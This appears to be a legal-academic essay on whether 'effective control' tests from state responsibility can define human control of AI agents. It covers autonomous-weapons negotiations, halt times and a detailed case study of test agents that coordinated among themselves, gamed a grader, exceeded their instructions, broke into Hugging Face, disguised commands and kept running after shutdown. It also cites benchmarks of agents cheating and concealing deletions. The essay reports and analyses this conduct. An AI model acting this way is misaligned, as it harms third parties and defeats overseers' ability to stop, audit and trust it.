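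Tracing is closer to the law. It may lead back to a manager or developer who was not present when the agent acted, much as Boutin looks beyond a weapon's operator to the officials who tested and deployed it. If the shipping company's managers did not know that the agent could exploit security flaws, its action could not be traced to them, though it might be traced to the developer.

Abbink and colleagues warn against choosing a definition of control for its consequences. To make someone liable, a legislature could declare that a manager controls an agent, but this would give the manager no more power over the agent. Abbink and colleagues also think "meaningful" control should be compatible with the criteria that existing law uses to assign duties and responsibility. This supports borrowing from the legal tests, but the criteria differ from field to field, so anyone who borrows one has to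 decide what the definition is for.

Having someone present who could stop a system is not always enough to keep it under human control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car did not brake in time, and the operator did not intervene. The criminal case ended with only the operator liable, although the US National Transportation Safety Board named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. The operator was formally able to stop the car, but whether they could realistically do so depended on attention, training and the design of the job. A test of legal authority alone would not account for these factors.

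### The Geneva text on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument. Their definition of these weapons, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

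The definition depends on what a system can do. Shortly before the group adopted it, the chair recorded that a system's design purpose and main function were irrelevant, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a weapon falls within the definition even when an officer approves every shot. Effective control, by contrast, depends on what people actually did. A definition based on capability suits a rule about which systems need safeguards, but it cannot establish whether people controlled a particular attack.

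The chair also distinguished between personnel picking out a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation, and personnel naming a class of targets and letting the system choose within it. A system that chooses within a class is covered. The same distinction would be useful for other agents. If an employee tells an agent to "contact whoever can release the container" instead of naming five port officials for it to email, the agent chooses the recipients.

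The boundary of the system is less clear. In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and software, the parts that make up the weapon may change from one attack to the next. An agent that recruits other agents and tools raises the same difficulty, since a company might have a stop button for its own agent but not for the ones that agent has recruited.

The elements include a requirement of control and human judgement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair explained that the purpose of this requirement is compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that the text specifies how people exercise control. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed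 limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. Such limits are easy to adapt to an AI agent, as a list of permitted websites, an expiry time or a spending cap. They also work when nobody is monitoring the agent, provided it cannot get around them.

Some drafts also addressed prediction. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep a ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also defended a requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) had objected in January that similar wording about the weapons' effects had been dropped from the draft. These requirements resemble the knowledge element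 of command responsibility, but they apply before anyone launches the weapon. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

States disagreed even about the word "control". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the United States refused to accept "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The two phrases differ in meaning, because an officer can act carefully and in good faith while launching a weapon that nobody can recall. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase.

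In another United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that governments had to keep the concept of human control to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. This argument is more persuasive about the responsibility of individuals than that of states, since a state is responsible for its army's strikes without any control test.

In a July 2026 attack in Ukraine, the operators could control a drone only before launch. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Russian operators programmed an experimental AI-guided drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without any link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. As in the setting with no live monitoring, the operators had chosen a type of target and sent the drone off, but here they also had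 no way to stop it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the September text covers control before and during deployment, but that once jamming cuts a drone's link, humans can control it only through decisions they made before launch.

The November 2026 Review Conference did not turn the elements into law. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW's consensus rule let the United States and Russia block a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states as supporting or open to one. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

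*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the conference. By about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Geneva text therefore offers useful ideas about control, but it concerns only lethal weapons and contains no binding definition that a court or regulator could apply to an AI agent.

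### Technical, operational and command attribution

Two papers from October 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, deal with autonomous cyber weapons. Malik and colleagues set out the Tripartite Attribution Framework, which divides attribution into three independent findings:

- **Technical attribution:** forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's "effective control" carried out the operation.
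- **Operational attribution:** a documented authorisation identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
- **Command attribution:** the commander who authorised the system knew, or ought to have known, what kinds of things it would do, but did not take reasonable steps against unlawful use.

Malik and colleagues also propose a non-legal level, under which a government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon.

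Three real cases illustrate the framework. The NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017. Malik and colleagues consider its technical attribution to Russia established, because an American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers cited reused code and overlapping servers. For Stuxnet, they find strong technical evidence but no public record of who authorised the operation. Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that US authorities attribute to China, left weaker technical evidence, and the chain of command behind it is undocumented.

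Both papers use "effective control" correctly when they discuss state responsibility. They describe it as the demanding Nicaragua test for proxies and argue that a military cyber unit's operation is attributable under Article 4 without it. But Malik and colleagues also use the phrase in their definition of technical attribution without explaining what it means there. It can hardly mean the Nicaragua test, because that would require proof of who directed the specific operation, which shared code and servers cannot provide on their own.

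They may mean only that the system belonged to the state or that its officers operated it. If so, a different term would be safer, because a state can own a system it no longer controls. Suppose a state's agent copies itself to foreign servers and keeps attacking after its operators have lost contact. Every copy would carry the same technical fingerprints, so investigators would trace the attack to that state. The evidence would be just as strong whether or not anyone there could still stop the agent.

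Command attribution has the opposite problem. It draws on Article 28 of the Rome Statute but omits that article's requirement of effective control, which would be useful to ask about for an autonomous weapon. The definition mentions only knowledge and a failure to act. It also measures fault, so a commander who supervised a weapon closely and took every reasonable precaution would not meet the definition, despite having more control than a careless commander.

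Operational attribution avoids the term and is more practical. A record of who configured and activated an agent, and within what limits, would help with almost any test. The record should serve only as evidence, though, because under Article 4 an army's operation is the state's act even if the army destroyed the record or never kept one. An authorisation also would not prove continuing control, since the shipping company could produce the same document whether an employee watched the agent all day or went home.

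### Loss of control and the time it takes to stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addresses a more extreme situation. It uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no ready way to regain it. This definition covers control by anyone and looks ahead to whether people can recover it, whereas a court applying the legal tests asks whether a particular state or commander had control during a past operation.

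In the shipping example, the company has lost control of the copied agent, but humanity may not have. If the firm that rents out the servers can find the copy and shut it down, the situation does not meet the report's definition. The same is true if criminals steal an agent and run it themselves, since somebody controls it. The agent with no live monitoring is not lost either, because the company can stop it on Monday. The medicines still arrive late in all of these cases, so a definition limited to irrecoverable loss would miss a lot of harm.

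One way to describe the less extreme cases is to measure time. Counting from the moment an agent starts on a harmful course, people can prevent the harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the terms on the left are the time it takes someone to notice, to decide to stop the agent and to make the stop work, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the harm becomes irreversible.

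In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The 35-second figure is good evidence of available control, and more informative than a promise of "human oversight", because outsiders could in principle test it.

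Suppose the shipping company could stop its agent as quickly, in 35 seconds. An employee notices the agent probing the booking system after two minutes and takes another minute to decide to halt it, so the agent stops after 3 minutes 35 seconds. If the agent needs ten minutes to change the queue, the employee prevents the change. If it needs only 20 seconds, even an employee who reacted instantly would be too late, because the halt itself takes longer than that.

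Detection can take far longer than a 35-second halt. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion 54 days after it happened, and a fast halt would have made no difference unless someone had noticed sooner. Deciding to stop an agent can also be slow. In the Anthropic incidents that the Lowy Institute describes, the attacks went on for hours even though the warning was in the company's logs.

The 35-second figure is also limited to stopping a model's output, which does not recall an email the agent has sent or end a program it has started on someone else's computer. A central system might not reach a copy running elsewhere, either. OpenAI now addresses that risk separately by running its frontier training without live internet access, which makes it harder for a model to get out.

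Nayak and colleagues go further and try to express meaningful human control as a single score. They rate a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The score is a weighted average:

$$\text{MHC} = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

A weapon gets full marks for override if a designated operator can abort it at any moment. It gets full marks for time if hours pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible, and no marks if both happen at once. The pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian, from 0.875 when that chance is 85 per cent to 0.98 for a wholly civilian target such as a hospital. None of the eleven real operations in the paper passes. Stuxnet scores 0.44 and Volt Typhoon 0.66.

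Nayak and colleagues describe the weights as illustrative, and the pass mark rests on an assumed ratio of military advantage to harm that no court has adopted. Averaging the scores can also hide a fatal weakness in one area behind strength in another. A weapon with zero for time and perfect marks for everything else would score 0.90, above the 0.875 pass mark, even though its harm would be irreversible by the time anyone could see it.

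Nayak and colleagues recognise this and also call for a separate check on each dimension. Most of the benefit would come from these checks. For a company's agent, they could be limits on how long a warning may take to reach someone with authority to stop the agent, how long that person may take to decide, and how long the halt may take to work. The company could run regular drills to show that it can meet these limits.

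## Where do the tests break down for delegated action?

The control tests are least useful when a deployer gives an agent a goal and supplies everything it runs on but does not direct its actions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The agents could not have operated without OpenAI, but if OpenAI is treated as the state and the agents as its proxy, OpenAI did not have effective control of the break-in.

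Writers on AI call this a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody had the knowledge and control that would normally justify holding them responsible. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. A deployer who cannot predict what an agent will do or stop it lacks both.

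The gap is smaller in the law of state responsibility than this suggests, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs without any control test. The gap arises when a proxy runs the agent, or when someone uses the tests to define human control.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. Each agent received a program and one specified flaw, and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test ran without many of the safeguards in the company's public products and without the monitors that OpenAI uses elsewhere to read its models' reasoning.

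Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for other agents in a software store they all used.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to compute their flags, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack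 could not have raised any scores.

Two of these investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety group. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. Their evidence about what the agents did is strong, because they had about 1,300 transcripts and estimate that these cover over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They are less sure of their finer judgments about the agents' reasoning. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5 per cent of the agents were instances of that model.

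OpenAI's management was outside the scope of their work. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fill in some of what staff decided. Together, the three accounts give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents. |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team notices such access and the messages. |
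| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads researchers to a message board. Staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Agent activity crashes the software store. OpenAI investigates, fixes some weaknesses and replaces the store, which erases the board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials online, break into its servers and spread through its systems. |
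| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–21 July | An alert reaches OpenAI's security team, which traces the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI discloses its involvement. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models and finds a last version still running on 29 July. |

The agents obtained limited private data and several sets of credentials from Hugging Face. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

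No state took part, so the rules of attribution did not apply. The control tests would matter if a private contractor had run the same test for a government, and that hypothetical shows where they break down.

### Delegation sets a goal, not an operation

Effective control concerns the operation in which a violation occurred, but the operation here is hard to identify. It could be the ExploitGym test, which OpenAI planned, started and could end, or the break-in, which nobody at OpenAI started or knew about. The Bosnian Genocide judgment left a similar doubt about Srebrenica, but human forces tend to leave orders and plans that help a court work out what they set out to do.

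These agents' purpose changed as they worked. Wijk and colleagues describe the agents first trying to solve their tasks, then looking for a general way to fool the grader, and then attacking a company outside the test. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task had been an exploit challenge and that it had "diverged" into work for a swarm.

A claimant could reply that whoever sets the goal also sets the limits of the operation, so everything an agent does in pursuit of the goal is part of that operation. This is a good argument when the goal is loose. A government that has a contractor's agent "find a way into that network" can hardly call the route the agent chose a separate operation. Mačák's warning about deliberately vague orders supports the same conclusion.

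The reply is weaker on the Hugging Face facts because the instructions were narrow, giving each agent one program to attack and one flaw to use. A court would have to hold that a deployer controls everything its agent does in pursuit of its goal, including things the deployer ruled out, to treat the break-in as part of the operation. That rule may be sensible, but it would make deployers responsible for deploying an agent rather than for controlling it.

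### An agent can be dependent and undirected

The contras kept fighting after the United States cut its aid. A comparable test of dependence in the Hugging Face attack had the opposite result. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, and the attack was already winding down when the company locked out the remaining agents.

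The agents therefore meet the first condition of complete dependence more clearly than any armed group the International Court of Justice has considered. They used some outside servers to stage the attack, but the models choosing each step ran on OpenAI's computers. The agents clearly fail the second condition, however, because nobody at OpenAI was running their activities.

A patron that keeps a militia alive usually wants a say in what it does, so lawyers seldom had to deal with a wide gap between dependence and control. The gap can be wider for an AI agent, because its deployer can keep it running without directing what it does.

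The best answer is that OpenAI had directed the agents earlier, by training them, and that this shaped their habits more thoroughly than any foreign government has shaped a militia's. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then rewarded them. It also believes that the unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams.

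But OpenAI did not mean to teach either habit, and it would be odd to call an unwanted side effect "direction". Training fits better as evidence of fault, or as a separate kind of control that a developer exercises before any operation begins. Training also does not connect a state to an agent that the state's contractor rents from someone else, since neither the state nor the contractor trained the model.

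### Instructions do not reliably bind

ExploitGym instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents discussed this restriction at length and went to enormous effort to get around it. A state is generally not responsible for a proxy that disobeys its lawful instructions. This rule makes sense if the state can reasonably expect obedience, and researchers can measure how often an AI agent disobeys.

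The security company Gray Swan published such measurements at the start of December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

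OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column below gives the chance of at least one cheat in $n$ runs, calculated from the published rates as $1-(1-p)^n$, assuming that runs are independent and each carries the same risk $p$.

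| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% |

Even the best model would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 such runs. These were tests of ordinary work, so the rates do not predict how often an agent would break into a foreign ministry. Other evidence is closer to that case. The UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests in which cheating meant leaving the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 per cent, over 475 runs each. METR's *Documented AI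 Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something.

Human proxies disobey too, and the law has long had rules for that. Instructions also affect how AI agents behave. After the incident, OpenAI measured how prone a model was to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

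One way to adapt the existing rule is to treat a published failure rate as evidence of whether a proxy's unauthorised act was incidental to its mission. If a ministry knows that its contractor will use a model that cheats in half of its runs, it can hardly treat a forbidden shortcut as unrelated to the mission. A violation looks more like a departure from the mission if the model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred. No court has reasoned this way, and the commentary does not mention probabilities.

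### Several companies each hold part of the control

Other companies held important parts of the control in the Hugging Face case, even though OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and user. A different company made the software store, and the agents staged their attack from a customer's workspace on Modal, a cloud service. Hugging Face was the first to stop them. It locked them out and contacted Modal on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's security team received its alert. Hugging Face and Modal could cut off the agents' access to the systems under attack, although neither had any authority over the agents.

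Control is usually spread across several parties. A government's contractor might rent a model from one firm, run it through a second firm's software and host it with a third. According to Reed and colleagues, the user at the end of such a chain may not know the risks because suppliers keep what they know confidential or do not realise that they have created a risk, and because some risks appear only when one supplier's product is combined with another's. Anita Srinivasan (2026) objects that debates about liability still assume a simple line from developer to deployer to user. Rossini (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers.

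Much of this complexity is irrelevant to attribution. If the contractor acted on a ministry's orders, it does not matter who owned the servers.

The complexity matters more when the tests are used to define control. Under the reasoning in Nuhanović, two bodies can share effective control, so there need not be a single controller. But this does not help if each party has only a small part of the control, such as the power to cancel a password or switch off a server. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and make the others responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is a reasonable way to divide duties, but it does not establish that anyone was in control.

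### Agents direct other agents

Another agent, rather than a person, directed much of what the agents did that July. It had a large budget and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, they found that nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes through intermediaries. Other agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and told the others when to wait and when to proceed.

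An agent once held back because, according to its logged reasoning, it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation to continue. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

A court looking for the usual signs of effective control would find many of them in this attack. The coordinating agents assigned targets, supervised the work and decided when it should pause. But these agents were software, which cannot bear responsibility under the Articles, so showing that they directed the attack does not identify anyone who could answer for it.

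Even when a deployer sets up a team of agents on purpose, the team may act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams*, a study from November 2026, found this in cooperative teams working on software and consulting tasks, although every team member had individually gone through alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave safely. The study attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems they came across.

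The study draws on research about people, including the bystander experiments of the 1960s and Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Teams of agents became safer when one agent was the named safety lead, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for everyone to follow. Giving the team a group chat or having the agents criticise one another's work did not consistently help.

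This supports the best reply to the problem, that a deployer can decide how a team of agents is organised and should answer for that choice. A person who launches a hundred agents is responsible for what they do to one another, much as an officer who releases several drones is responsible if they collide. If that person acted for a state, the chain of command among the agents does not matter legally.

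Appointing an AI safety lead may improve a team's behaviour, but a court could not hold the lead responsible, so a legal rule would also need to name a human. Nobody could have appointed a lead for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not created a team and the agents formed one against its wishes.

### Speed can make the power to stop nominal

Within three hours of the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about 200 every half hour. Nobody could have read and judged them all as they arrived. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity behind it, but the agent that received the "GO" message had six minutes.

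But the incident as a whole was slow enough for people to stop it. On 11 July, agents obtained files from a Hugging Face server before dawn and gained the ability to run their own commands there at around four in the afternoon. They were still spreading through the company's systems the next morning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A half-hour pause would have given people enough time to intervene if anyone had been watching, so the lack of monitoring explains why nobody stopped the agents better than their speed does.

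To handle faster incidents, OpenAI wants to build fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which takes people out of the last step. The shutdown can still count as human control if people choose the limits in advance and test that the system works, as with Boutin's air defence system.

Automatic monitoring also needs trustworthy records, and the agents had begun to interfere with them. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had swapped one command for another, so that some commands were not what they appeared to be. All the cases they found were small trials, and the apparent purpose was to deceive the test's grader, not OpenAI's staff. Still, a claimant who wants to prove effective control needs reliable logs of who approved what, and a log that an agent can rewrite may not show what the agent did or what its supervisors saw.

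### A control test rewards letting go

If a government has an officer approve each target that a contractor's AI agent attacks, it has effective control and is responsible for the attacks. If it instead pays for the same agent and asks not to hear any details, it can deny control, even though this arrangement is more dangerous.

The Tadić judges worried that governments would disguise their control of a militia. A government using an AI agent may have no control to disguise, because it can give up control and still have the agent do useful work. A control test therefore gives governments a reason not to watch their agents, and it would give private deployers the same reason if it applied to them. A looser test, such as overall control, would lower the threshold but keep this incentive, since a government could stay below it by leaving the planning to the agent as well.

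Other rules limit how much a state can gain this way. If the second government told the contractor what it wanted, that counts as an instruction under Article 8. If the government knew what the agent was likely to do, it might be responsible for its own encouragement or for a failure of due diligence. Governments also have practical reasons to keep control of an agent, since an uncontrolled one might attack an ally or expose the campaign.

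These answers cover most of the easy cases, but not the case of a government that gives a contractor general funding, issues no particular order and learns nothing specific about the contractor's operations. Due diligence is the rule most likely to apply to that government, though it may not bind states in cyberspace.

### The case against "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues think this way of looking at the incident is a mistake. They object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" because these words draw attention away from the managers who set the goals and the safeguards. In their view, investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. This matters in practice because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident.

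Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first warning on 26 May and the discovery of the last running model on 29 July, and list the decisions people made in between. Staff saw unauthorised internet access and did not shut anything down. In June, staff advised that the test could continue after an alert. In July, staff found that agents had gained administrator powers over the software store, made partial repairs and restarted the tests two days later. Nguyen and colleagues describe these as conventional failures of safeguards, for which a company can be accountable in the ordinary way.

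In its account of the break-in, OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also writes that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That accurately describes the break-in, but under an effective control test it would also be a defence. A court that asked who directed the attack would find that nobody did, and might stop there. It could instead call witnesses to establish who restarted the tests on 7 July and what they knew.

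Nguyen and colleagues sometimes overstate the point. They write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. This is hard to deny as a claim about causes, but it does not show what any manager knew or intended. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Nguyen and colleagues also list the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June. Wijk and colleagues date that traffic to July, on a board that did not yet exist in June, so the warning that staff overlooked was less dramatic than the list suggests.

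They also say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI did stop the agents once it tried, so it had the power to stop them, but this does not show that anyone was controlling them in July. Studying the agents' behaviour does not necessarily help the company either. The finding that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat implicates the people who set those tasks, gave some agents enough budget to run for days and left the monitors off.

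### Rules that do not depend on control

Lawmakers can avoid many of these problems by making someone responsible without asking who was in control. California has done part of this in private law. As Srinivasan explains, its AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. An injured person must still prove the rest of the case. A United Nations model law on automated contracts takes a similar approach. According to Reed and colleagues, it holds the user of a contracting system to the system's deals, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

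An older and stronger example is Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It also requires the state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies. Companies could operate there on condition that a state took responsibility for them.

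If a similar rule had covered AI when OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites, Australia could have held the United States responsible without showing that American officials instructed or controlled the company. It would have had to show only that the test was an American national activity and that the intrusion broke an obligation under the treaty. Such a rule would also give states a strong reason to supervise their companies, because they could not avoid responsibility by leaving them unsupervised.

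The comparison with space law has weaknesses. In 1967 only a few countries could launch anything into space, and a rocket launch is expensive and easy to see, whereas millions of people can start an AI agent. If a Brazilian firm runs an American model on servers in Ireland, each of the three states could plausibly call the agent's work another state's national activity. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty attributes private conduct to the state or only obliges the state to make sure that private bodies follow the treaty. On either reading, Article VI depends on the treaty's other obligations, and no comparable treaty sets out what AI agents may not do.

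Liability for damage is a separate matter. Under the space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union settled for 3 million in 1981. Canada did not have to prove that a Soviet operator controlled the satellite as it fell. A similar rule would suit an agent that has escaped its deployer's control, provided investigators could trace the agent to the state that launched it.

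In 2016 the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed something comparable for war. An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village although nobody intended the result or was reckless about it, so no one would be guilty of a war crime. She argued that states should be accountable for such "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of war that give rise to state responsibility. She compared the idea to the growth of tort law during the Industrial Revolution, when dangerous machines injured people although no one had criminal intent. Nayak and colleagues write that the case for her regime rests on the absence of an individual with the required intent.

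An army's use of the weapon is already the state's act, so a war torts regime would add less to attribution than to compensation. Victims of an unlawful attack rarely have an effective way to claim money, and the regime could give them one. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which was attacked in peacetime by agents that a private company ran.

Nayak and colleagues have drafted a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous cyber weapons cause while acting within the limits it authorised, whether or not a human took part in the targeting. The state could avoid responsibility by proving that the weapon had a passing score on their measure of human control when it was deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The wording needs work because the clause covers only action within the authorised limits, while the exception applies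 only to action outside the programmed ones. If drafters widened the clause to cover all harm, the exception would give states a defence they do not now have under Articles 4 and 7.
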